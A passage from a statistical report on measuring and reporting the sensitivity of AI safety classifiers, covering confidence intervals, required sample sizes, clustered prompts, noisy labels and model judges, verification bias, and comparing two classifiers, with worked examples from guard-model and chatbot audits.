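| 90% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 99% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% |

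At a true sensitivity of 99%, about 37% of tests with 100 positives have no misses. The Wald interval for each of those tests is 100% to 100%, which excludes the true sensitivity.

Wilson's interval also has a weakness. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage can fall as low as 83.8% in large samples when the true proportion is very close to 0% or 100%. For example, if a classifier with a true sensitivity of 99.96% misses one of 400 positives, the Wilson interval ends just below 99.96%. The interval therefore contains the true sensitivity only when the classifier misses none, which happens in 85% of such tests. With one miss, the error is small in practice, because the interval ends within a hundredth of a percentage point of the true value. Brown and colleagues give a correction for results with only a few misses.

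They recommend either Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified version of Wilson's that amounts to adding two successes and two failures and then using the Wald formula. It is slightly wider, and *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) showed that it has the greatest expected length of the alternatives compared. It is also easier to calculate by hand, but this hardly matters with software, since SciPy, a standard Python library, calculates both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals in one line.

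Statisticians disagree more about Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", and Bowyer and colleagues also find it too wide. In comments printed with the 2001 paper, Corcoran and Mehta reply that they would rather an interval contain the true value too often than too seldom, and Casella argues that a 95% interval should contain it at least 95% of the time. They favour the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, a refined exact method that keeps this guarantee but is narrower than Clopper–Pearson. In Corcoran and Mehta's calculations for samples of 25, it was at most 2.5 points wider than the Jeffreys interval on average, and it was narrower than Wilson's for true proportions above 90%.

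The choice of interval depends on its purpose. Wilson's interval is a good default for describing a result. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it for the rates at which language models gave unsafe answers. For deciding whether a classifier meets a requirement, guaranteed coverage is worth the extra width, because someone may deploy the classifier based on the result. The report should name the method in either case.

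### Perfect scores

If a classifier's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent positives is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = −2.996. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is very close to −*m*, so *m* is about 3/*n*. By this approximation, known as the rule of three, a tester who sees no misses in *n* positives can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 3/*n*. The limit is about 3% with 100 positives and about 0.3% with 1,000. The approximation is slightly conservative, giving 15% for 20 positives when the exact limit is 13.9%.

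The rule gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% chance of error at one end. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, and ln(0.025) is −3.69, so its limit is about 3.7/*n*. Reports of perfect scores use both limits, which usually explains small discrepancies between them.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 100% on real patient records. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review the records of patients in north-west England for unsafe prescribing. The system first flags whether a patient has a problem that needs action, so its sensitivity is defined in the same way as a content filter's. An experienced clinician found such problems in 206 of 277 patients, and the system had flagged all 206. The paper gives a 95% interval of 98.2% to 100%.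 Wilson's formula gives the lower end as 206/(206 + 3.84), or 98.2%, and Clopper–Pearson agrees to one decimal place. The rule of three gives 98.5% because it is one-sided.

The study checked three things, and the flag was only the first. The system identified all the problems correctly, without adding wrong ones, in 121 of the 206 patients who had a problem (58.7%). In the other 85, it got some right but missed others or raised false concerns. It proposed a correct remedy for 71 of the 121, so its whole output was right for 34.5% of the 206 patients. The "sensitivity of 100%" is accurate for the flag, but a doctor who assumed it also covered the specific problems and remedies would be badly misled.

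Even the 206 of 206 is less certain than its interval suggests. The clinician reviewed each record while seeing the system's output. If the system missed a problem, the clinician may have been more likely to miss it too, and the patient would then have counted as a negative instead of a miss. Normand and colleagues looked for this effect by running the system ten times on each patient. Patients flagged in the first run were flagged again in 96.4% of repeat runs. At that rate, the system would flag about 199 of the 206 in a typical run, and 96.4% is well below the lower end of the interval. The interval doesn't account for this problem because its formula assumes the labels are correct.

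### Three verdicts

Buyers, regulators and developers often set a level of sensitivity that a classifier has to reach. With a required level of 95%, a test can lead to three verdicts:

- The classifier has been shown to meet the level if the whole interval is above 95%.
- It has been shown to fall short if the whole interval is below 95%.
- The test is undecided if the interval includes 95%.

With 400 positives and Wilson's interval, the results divide as follows.

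| Caught | Observed sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict at a required 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 392 of 400 | 98.0% | 96.1–99.0% | Meets the level |
| 380 of 400 | 95.0% | 92.4–96.7% | Undecided |
| 376 of 400 | 94.0% | 91.2–95.9% | Undecided |
| 360 of 400 | 90.0% | 86.7–92.6% | Falls short |

Catching at least 389 would show that the classifier meets the level, and catching 371 or fewer would show that it falls short. Any count from 372 to 388 is undecided, so in a test of this size an observed sensitivity of 96% or even 97% is not enough to show that the classifier meets the level.

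A result reported only as "below 95%" could come from a failed test or an undecided one. With 372 to 379 caught, the classifier may well meet the requirement, and a bigger test might show that it does. At 371 or fewer, a bigger test would probably confirm that it doesn't. JUN, the chatbot for women on probation, fell short of 95% because its whole interval lay below 89%, so its developer needs a better classifier. The test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier was undecided because the reconstructed interval includes 95%, so Anthropic may only need more test prompts.

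When the verdict is undecided, the decision depends on who has to prove what. A hospital buying a crisis detector can reasonably insist on proof that it meets the required level, and turn it down if the verdict is undecided. A regulator who wants to penalise a company for missing the level needs proof that its detector fell short, which an undecided verdict does not provide. The report should give the verdict separately from the decision, so that readers with different responsibilities can use the same test.

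### One-sided limits

A buyer who asks only whether sensitivity is at least 95% needs just a one-sided lower limit, which Wilson's formula gives with 1.645 in place of 1.96. For 380 of 400, this limit is 92.9%, compared with 92.4% for the lower end of the two-sided interval. The tester can then report that "with 95% confidence, the sensitivity is at least 92.9%". To show that a classifier falls short, the tester checks that the one-sided upper limit, also calculated with 1.645, is below 95%.

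The report has to specify whether its confidence limits are one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided 95% limit is the same number as one end of a two-sided 90% interval, so reporting both one-sided limits as "a 95% interval" overstates the confidence.

The exact method is also worth using for one-sided limits. Brown and colleagues note that the distribution's skew partly cancels out in a two-sided interval but can be the larger source of error in a one-sided one. For a classifier with a perfect score, Wilson's formula puts the one-sided limit above 95% after only 52 positives. But a classifier whose true sensitivity is exactly 95% has a 6.9% chance of catching 52 in a row (0.95⁵² = 0.069), which is more than the 5% that the tester promised. The Clopper–Pearson limit requires 59 in a row, for which the chance is 4.8%.

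### How many positives a test needs

A test needs at least 59 positives to show a sensitivity of at least 95% with one-sided 95% confidence, and the classifier must catch all of them. A classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would catch all *n* positives with probability 0.95ⁿ, which must be no more than 0.05. This probability is 5.1% with 58 positives and 4.8% with 59.

If the plan allows one miss, the chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one must be 5% or less, which takes 93 positives. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

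| Level to be shown | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

By the rule of three, the numbers in the first column are close to 3 divided by the permitted miss rate, so reducing that rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many positives. A developer with 300 expert-written prompts can show a sensitivity of 99% if the classifier catches all of them, but even that result could not show 99.9%.

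These are the smallest tests that could succeed, and a good classifier will often fail them. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 98% comfortably exceeds a requirement of 95%, but it has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. The chance of passing rises with the number of positives:

| Test plan for a required 95% | True sensitivity 97% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 positives, no misses allowed | 17% | 30% | 55% |
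| 93 positives, one miss allowed | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| 400 positives, 12 misses allowed | 58% | 94% | over 99.9% |

All three plans give a classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% no more than a 5% chance of passing, so they protect the buyer equally well. The larger test mainly protects the developer, because a good classifier is less likely to get an undecided verdict.

A tester who expects the true sensitivity to be close to the required level needs far more positives. If the true sensitivity is 98%, about 240 positives give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 95%. If it is 96%, the same chance requires roughly 2,700. Where harmful examples are scarce or dangerous to write, collecting that many may not be feasible, and it is better to find that out before the test.

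### Fixing the rules before the test

The tester should write down the required level, the number of positives and the stopping rule before running the classifier. A developer who can change any of these after seeing the results could use it to turn a disappointing result into a pass.

The required level should come from the harm that a miss would do and from what happens to the messages that get through. A level chosen to fit the result doesn't test the classifier, because almost any classifier would pass. For example, after a classifier catches 380 of 400 messages, its developer could pick 92% and announce that it "exceeds the required 92%", since the one-sided lower limit is 92.9%. The limit itself is sound, and the developer is free to publish it.

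Changing the number of positives does alter the error rate. Suppose a developer plans a test of 59, sees one miss, and carries on to 93 because the table allows one miss there. If there are two misses by then, the developer carries on to 124. Each line of the table is correct by itself, but together they give a poor classifier several chances. For a true sensitivity of exactly 95%, the probability of passing at some point is:

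| Latest point at which the developer may stop | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 59 positives | 4.8% |
| 93 positives | 7.5% |
| 124 positives | 9.3% |
| 153 positives (three misses allowed) | 10.6% |

After four looks at the results, the risk of passing a classifier that only just reaches 95% is more than double the risk stated in the report. Starting again with new prompts has a similar effect. Such a classifier has a nearly 10% chance of passing at least one of two separate tests of 59 prompts. Readers can allow for this only if the developer reports both tests.

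Stopping early because of failure is safer. If the plan allows no misses, the tester can stop at the first one, since the classifier can no longer pass. But the observed sensitivity is then misleading, because the miss determined when the test ended. A first miss on the tenth prompt, for example, would give 90%. The report should say that the test stopped at the first miss, and should not present 9 out of 10 as an ordinary estimate.

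A tester who wants to look at the results before testing ends can plan for it. Medical researchers often run trials in stages. In his comment on the 2001 paper, Santner mentions methods by Jennison and Turnbull and by Duffy and Santner for calculating confidence intervals for a proportion from such trials. These methods account for the planned stopping points, so the stated confidence still holds. The ordinary formulas assume that the number of positives did not depend on the results, so a report that uses them should give both the planned number of positives and the number run.

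## Errors that the simple interval leaves out

A Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for only one source of error, the random selection of test items. It is correct if the positives are independent of one another, the labels are right, reviewers check every item, nobody adjusts the classifier after seeing the results, and the test messages resemble those in real use. Few safety tests meet all these conditions, and a larger test does not solve most of the problems this causes.

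### Near-duplicate prompts

Developers often write a few dozen harmful prompts, known as seeds, and produce variants of each by paraphrasing or translating it. A classifier that misses one variant will probably miss others, so ten variants of one seed carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. Messages from the same conversation have the same problem. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, warns that the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas both assume independent items.

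The intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the classifier always catches or misses a whole cluster together. For clusters of *m* items, the variance of the observed sensitivity is larger than for independent items by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

because each item also varies together with the *m* − 1 others in its cluster. This factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of positives by it gives the number of independent positives that would be equally informative.

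Suppose a developer makes 900 positives from 90 seeds, with ten variants of each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 900 positives carry about as much information as 243 independent ones. If the classifier catches 855 of them (95%), the ordinary Wilson interval is 93.4% to 96.2%. With 243 in place of 900, it is 91.5% to 97.1%. A buyer who requires 93% would accept the classifier based on the narrower interval, but the wider one extends below 93%, so the test doesn't establish that the classifier meets the requirement.

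With a correlation of 0.3 and a miss rate of 5%, a classifier that misses one variant has a 33.5% chance of missing any given other variant of the same seed (5% plus 0.3 times the remaining 95%). Adding variants soon stops helping, and new seeds are much more useful. With 100 variants for each of the 90 seeds, the developer would have 9,000 positives, but they would give only as much information as 293 independent ones, and no number of variants could raise that above 90/0.3 = 300.

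Testers can measure the effect of clustering from their own results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For clusters of equal size, the calculation is short:

1. For each seed, subtract the average number of misses per seed from the actual number, and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for all the seeds.
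3. Take the square root of the sum and divide it by the total number of positives.

In the example, the average is 45/90 = 0.5 misses per seed. If 11 seeds had four misses each, one had a single miss and the other 78 had none, the squared differences from that average would add up to 154.5. The clustered standard error would be √154.5/900, or 1.38 percentage points, compared with 0.73 points from the ordinary formula. Squaring the ratio of these two errors gives a design effect of 3.6, so the tester could use 900/3.6 = 250 as the number of positives in Wilson's formula.

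Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics question in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

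The MGSM figure implies a *ρ* of about 0.28, so 0.3 is a realistic value for translations. None of these is a test of safety classifiers, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six paraphrases of each question to look for harmful tendencies in language models after further training. The design effects in six comparisons ranged from 0.9 to 3.0, so it is better to measure the design effect than to assume one.

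Kaplan resampled whole questions instead of using a formula. To do the same with the 90 seeds, a tester would draw 90 at random with replacement, take all ten variants of each, and calculate the sensitivity. The tester would repeat this 10,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The software library that Chandrahas describes has a function for this.

Neither method works for a perfect score, because a test without misses contains no information about *ρ*. The safe approach is to count each seed as one item. For 900 hits out of 900 from 90 seeds, the rule of three then gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 3/90, or 3.3%, instead of 0.33%.

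Readers should suspect this problem when a report mentions paraphrases, translations or templates but gives only the total number of prompts. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

Many safety classifiers are language models that choose their words partly at random, so they may flag a message on one run and not on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists differences in hardware behaviour as a cause of this variation. The system that reviewed NHS patient records, for example, repeated only 96.4% of its flags when Normand and colleagues ran it again.

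Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a test result into data noise, which comes from the choice of test items, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same item.

Suppose a classifier always flags 90% of harmful messages and flags each of the other 10% half the time. Its sensitivity is 95%. The variance per message is 0.0475, of which 0.0225 is data noise and 0.025 is prediction noise. If a tester runs the classifier once on each of 400 independent harmful messages, the standard error is √(0.0475/400), or 1.09 percentage points. The ordinary interval already includes both kinds of noise, because each verdict is a random answer to a randomly drawn message.

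Mistakes usually start when testers run the classifier several times on the same items. With five runs on the 400 positives, they could calculate a standard error for the average sensitivity in three ways:

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Treat the results as 2,000 independent positives | 0.49 points |
| Use only the variation between the five runs | 0.35 points |
| Average the five verdicts on each positive, then use the variation among the 400 averages | 0.83 points |

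Only the standard error of 0.83 is right for a claim about harmful messages in general. Treating the results as 2,000 separate positives ignores the clustering of the five verdicts on each message. The variation between runs doesn't reflect the choice of messages, because every run uses the same ones. With enough runs, a standard error based on that variation would approach zero, however few messages the test contained.

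The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computing tasks, reports intervals that account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks. These intervals did not overlap in four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs.

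Averaging over runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In the example, no number of runs could bring the standard error below 0.75 points. Miller advises testers to add runs only until the remaining prediction noise is small compared with the data noise.

Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, just to get steadier results. At a temperature of zero, a classifier that flags a message 60% of the time might always flag it, and one that flags it 40% of the time might never flag it. The test would then measure a different classifier from the one in the product, so testers should use the product's settings and report the temperature and the number of runs per item.

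### Wrong reference labels

A harmless message that someone has labelled harmful counts as a miss when the classifier correctly leaves it alone. If a share *v* of the labelled positives are truly harmful, and the classifier's false-positive rate on the rest is *q*, then

observed sensitivity = *v* × true sensitivity + (1 − *v*) × *q*.

Suppose a classifier flags 372 of 400 labelled positives (93%), but 4% of those labels are wrong and the false-positive rate is 1%. The true sensitivity is (0.93 − 0.04 × 0.01)/0.96, or 96.8%. About 16 of the 28 apparent misses are mislabelled negatives that the classifier was right not to flag.

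The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *v*. If experts recheck a random 100 of the positives and find four wrong labels, the interval for *v* runs from 90% to 98%. The corrected sensitivity could then be from about 94.5% to 100%, even before allowing for sampling error in the 400 messages. Rechecking all 400 would be better. Rechecking only the 28 apparent misses can only raise the sensitivity, because any wrong labels among the hits stay uncorrected.

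Labelling errors can also make a classifier look too good. Suppose a test contains 400 harmful messages, but the labellers overlook 20 subtle ones, which then count as negatives. If the classifier catches 361 of the other 380, its observed sensitivity is 95%. If it catches only five of the 20 subtle ones, its true sensitivity is 366/400, or 91.5%. The formula above does not correct for this because it takes the labelled positives as given, and here the classifier and the labellers tend to miss the same messages.

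*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON? (2024)* argues that because human labels are imperfect, a language model that labels text is not necessarily more accurate when it agrees with them more often. The best protection against labeling errors is to have at least two people label each item without seeing the classifier's output, and a third settle their disagreements. The report should state whether this was done and how often the first two agreed.

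### Labels from a model judge

Language models can label far more messages than people can, but treating their labels as the truth can badly distort a sensitivity. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose measuring the judge's errors on a small set of items with human labels. They use this to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a set tolerance. If the judge detects a share *TPR* of real failures and wrongly reports a share *FPR* of acceptable items, the rate it reports is

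*FPR* + (*TPR* − *FPR*) × true rate.

The tester recovers the true rate by subtracting *FPR* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *TPR* − *FPR*. Testers can also use this calculation to look for a classifier's misses in live traffic.

The invented classifier at the start of this report flagged 1,900 of 2,000 harmful messages and left 97,120 messages unflagged, of which 100 were harmful. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% reads all the unflagged messages. It reports 90 of the 100 real misses but also 970 harmless messages. Counting all 1,060 reports as misses would put the classifier's sensitivity at 1,900/2,960, or 64%. With the correction, the estimate returns to 95%.

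The correction works only because the example assumes we know the judge's error rates exactly. If the tester had estimated the FPR as 0.9%, the corrected sensitivity would be 90%. At 1.1%, the estimated number of misses would be negative. Even with 1,000 harmless messages to calibrate the judge, the standard error of the FPR would be about 0.3 points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 10,000 messages. When misses are this rare, a judge is more useful for finding candidates for human review than for estimating sensitivity directly.

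Feng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by making the test harder to pass. The pass mark depends on the number of items the judge labelled and on the numbers of real failures and acceptable items in the human-labelled set. They show that their test can be more powerful than one using the human labels alone, but only if the judge is good enough. In their simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method did worse than an ideal test in which the judge's error rates were known.

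The human-labelled items must also resemble those the judge will label. The harmful messages that a classifier misses are probably subtler than average, so a judge may detect a smaller share of them than its overall TPR suggests. Testers who use a judge to look for misses should calibrate it on messages that the classifier did not flag.

Messing studied the error that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. He used 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and had three judges score each contest with five versions of the instructions. The target was the average over all 15 combinations. Intervals based on a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 contests, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra contests narrowed the interval around the result for one judge and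 one version of the instructions.

In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide. An earlier abstract by Messing gave the range as 40% to 60%, the figure Kaplan cites. Messing recommends averaging over several judges and several versions of the instructions, which reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks but doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges make.

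### Reviewing only the flagged messages

Live traffic contains so many harmless messages that companies often review only those that some system has flagged. Reviewers can then count the correct flags but learn little about misses. If nobody checks unflagged messages, every known positive is a hit and the sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Beyond Simulations*, an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot is supposed to give users at risk crisis resources, such as the 988 helpline number, and a separate safety classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

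A model judge read each conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the safety classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings needed for the judge to flag one | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
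| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but without crisis resources from the chatbot | 3 | 0 |

Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations that the safety classifier had missed. The chatbot, Ash, had given crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues divide these three by the 800 conversations the judge flagged and report a failure rate of 0.38%. Clinicians did not review most of the 800, and many of the conversations they did review involved no risk, so 0.38% is not the share of at-risk users whom Ash failed.

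These counts can't give the safety classifier's sensitivity either. Clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught 456 of 536 known cases (85%). If half were, it caught 228 of 308 (74%). Both figures leave out any cases that the judge missed.

To fill this gap, clinicians also labelled 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the systems' verdicts. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six and five of the other 594. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six.

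Stamatis and colleagues report "100% sensitivity" for the judge, with a 95% interval of 54.1% to 100%. That is the Clopper–Pearson interval for six detections in six cases, so the judge could be missing almost half of all cases. The figure also applies only to the judge that ran the audit, not to the safety classifier that protects users.

The abstract also reports no failures in the 600 conversations and uses the rule of three to put the failure rate at no more than 0.50%. This rate covers all conversations, 99% of which needed no crisis resources, so a chatbot that never gave any would fail in only about 1% of them. If 1% of conversations involve risk, a failure rate of 0.50% would mean failing half of the users who needed help. For at-risk users, the relevant result is again six out of six.

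Combining the two parts of the audit gives a rough idea of the safety classifier's sensitivity. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved risk, there were about 200 cases, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, so its sensitivity was at most 60%. But the 1% comes from only six cases, and its 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 2.2%. If the true rate were 2.2%, sensitivity could be as high as 82%.

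Stamatis and colleagues also use the judge's sensitivity to estimate the total number of failures in the 20,000 conversations. Dividing the three known failures by 100% gives three, and dividing by 54.1% gives about 5.5. This assumes that the judge spots cases equally well whether the chatbot failed or succeeded. That may be false, because an indirect message could mislead both the judge and the chatbot. One user had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the safety classifier did not respond when the user later used only the code.

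A larger random sample would help most. At a prevalence of 1%, clinicians would need to read about 5,900 conversations to find 59 cases, the minimum for showing a sensitivity of 95%.

Medical researchers call the distortion from incomplete checking verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. It requires reviewers to check some of the unflagged items as well, and then scales each group up to its full size:

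1. Multiply the number of flagged messages by the share of reviewed flags that were harmful. This estimates the hits.
2. Multiply the number of unflagged messages by the share of reviewed unflagged messages that were harmful. This estimates the misses.
3. Divide the hits by the sum of hits and misses.

Suppose reviewers check all 2,880 flags from the invented classifier and find 1,900 harmful messages. They also check a random 5,000 of the 97,120 unflagged messages and find five harmful ones. Without the correction, the sensitivity would be 1,900/1,905, or 99.7%. But five in 5,000 is 0.1%, which implies about 97 misses among all the unflagged messages. The corrected sensitivity is 1,900/1,997, or 95.1%.

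The uncertainty comes almost entirely from those five misses. The Wilson interval for five out of 5,000 is 0.04% to 0.23%, which corresponds to a sensitivity between about 89% and 98%. Putting 1,900 out of 1,997 into an ordinary formula would wrongly give a far narrower interval.

The correction also assumes that, among messages with the same verdict, harmful ones are no more likely to be reviewed than harmless ones. Random selection ensures this, but selecting messages from user complaints does not. Reviewers can check more of the unflagged messages with high scores, where misses are more likely, as long as they record the sampling rate for each range of scores and scale up the counts from each range separately.

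### Settings chosen on the test data

The reported sensitivity will usually be too high if developers use the test results to choose the classifier's threshold, its instructions or the program that interprets its answers.

A developer might try ten equally good settings, each with a true sensitivity of 95%, on 400 positives. If the settings' errors were unrelated, the highest measured sensitivity would be about 1.6 points too high on average. Settings tested on the same prompts tend to miss the same ones, so the overestimate is usually smaller. But the simple interval for the best result is calculated as if the other nine settings hadn't been tried.

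A classifier's measured accuracy can depend heavily on its instructions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guard models with seven versions of their instructions on the same 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Reporting only the best version's result would therefore give a much too favourable impression of ShieldGemma-2B.

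Classifiers that answer in free text also need a parser, a program that turns each answer into a verdict. In Young's test, the parser could not match 13% to 21% of the answers from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model to any verdict. Counting those answers as flags would give a higher sensitivity than counting them as misses, although the classifier's answers would be the same.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used a parser to score two language models on 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a medical hazard. The parser searched the models' answers for words indicating an emergency or urgency, using lists written before the test. By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%), with a 95% interval whose upper limit was about 53%. If a different parser had counted 12 more answers as detections, the sensitivity would have been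 53.5%, above that limit. Fixing the word lists in advance prevents developers from adjusting them to improve the result, but the lists may still miss answers that express concern in other words.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model's misses by changing its internal activity while it answered. One method used the average difference between the model's internal activity on the 65 hazards it had detected and on the 79 it had missed. Of the several strengths they tried, a moderate one corrected five misses but lost five detections, while the highest corrected 19 and lost four, raising the total detected to 80 of 144 (55.6%). They derived the correction from the same cases they tested it on, so the gain on new patients could well be smaller. This strengthens their conclusion that the method works poorly, since it left 76% of the misses uncorrected even on these cases.

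Developers can solve this by adjusting everything on a development set, freezing the settings, and then running the classifier once on a test set they have not used. All variants of a seed have to go into the same set, because otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of prompts used for tuning. Someone should also check how the parser scored a random sample of answers, including those it counted as hits. Developers should report how many settings they tried and on which data.

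### Test prompts unlike real traffic

A classifier may do well on public test prompts because similar ones were in its training data. Young compared the accuracy of ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. The paper's table lists nine of them, with drops of 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but also the biggest drop. Young reports its accuracy on all 1,445 prompts as 85.3%, with an interval of 83.4% to 87.1%. On the new prompts alone, its accuracy was 33.8%. The interval correctly describes how much accuracy would vary between samples from the same mixture, but 90% of that mixture was public prompts.

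These figures are for accuracy, not sensitivity. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones (10 of 145), so a guard model that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new prompts even if its sensitivity stayed the same.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly what happened to sensitivity. Qwen3Guard-8B gave the correct verdict on 49 of the 145 new prompts. Depending on how many of the ten harmless ones it got right, it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. Young gives its sensitivity across all 935 harmful prompts as 82.0%, which means that it caught about 90% of the 800 public ones. The same calculation for three other models gives:

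| Guard model | Drop in accuracy on new prompts | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 53 to 62 points lower |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 39 to 48 points lower |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | Between 3 points lower and 6 points higher |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 points | Between 5 points lower and 4 points higher |

The sensitivity of Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B fell sharply. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its drop in accuracy comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts.

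Young suggests that the models may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder, and Young may have favoured kinds that seemed likely to succeed. Sensitivity on real traffic could therefore be higher or lower than on the new prompts. Researchers should state where their positives came from and whether they were public before the classifier was trained, and report results separately for new and public prompts.

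The most direct way to estimate sensitivity in use is to label a random sample of real traffic, as the clinicians did for Ash. If harmful messages are too rare for that, testers can measure sensitivity separately for each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is in real traffic. For example, a classifier might catch 98% of explicit messages and 70% of indirect ones. Its sensitivity would be 95.2% on a test where 90% of the harmful messages are explicit, but 84% in real traffic if half of the harmful messages there are indirect.

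Weighting needs a reliable estimate of the real mixture, and it can't make up for a kind of message that the test leaves out. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates.

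## Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs

A buyer choosing between two classifiers will often run both on the same harmful messages, with the same reference labels. The buyer can then compare their verdicts message by message, which can reveal a difference that would be uncertain from the two separate sensitivities alone.

Suppose classifiers A and B each screen the same 400 positives. A catches 380 (95%) and B catches 368 (92%). Sorting the messages by both verdicts gives this table:

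| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 365 | 15 | 380 |
| **A misses** | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| **Total** | 368 | 32 | 400 |

The classifiers disagree on 18 messages, of which A alone caught 15 and B alone caught three. Statisticians call these 18 the discordant pairs.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The 95% Wilson interval is 92.4% to 96.7% for A and 88.9% to 94.3% for B. The intervals overlap, and many readers would conclude that the test showed no real difference.

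Overlapping confidence intervals would not rule out a significant difference between A and B even if the two had screened separate samples. When two independent results have the same standard error *s*, their 95% intervals overlap until the results differ by 3.92*s*. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so a difference of 2.77*s* is significant at the 5% level. When the intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006.

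Testing both classifiers on the same messages makes the mistake worse. B missed 8% of all the messages but 85% of those that A missed (17 out of 20), because some messages are hard for both. If the sample happens to contain many hard messages, both sensitivities fall, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference between them. The usual test for two proportions doesn't account for this cancellation because it assumes the results are independent. For A and B, it gives a standard error of 1.74 percentage points for the difference and a p-value of 0.085.

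Miller gives the formula that includes the correlation *r* between the two sets of verdicts:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B).

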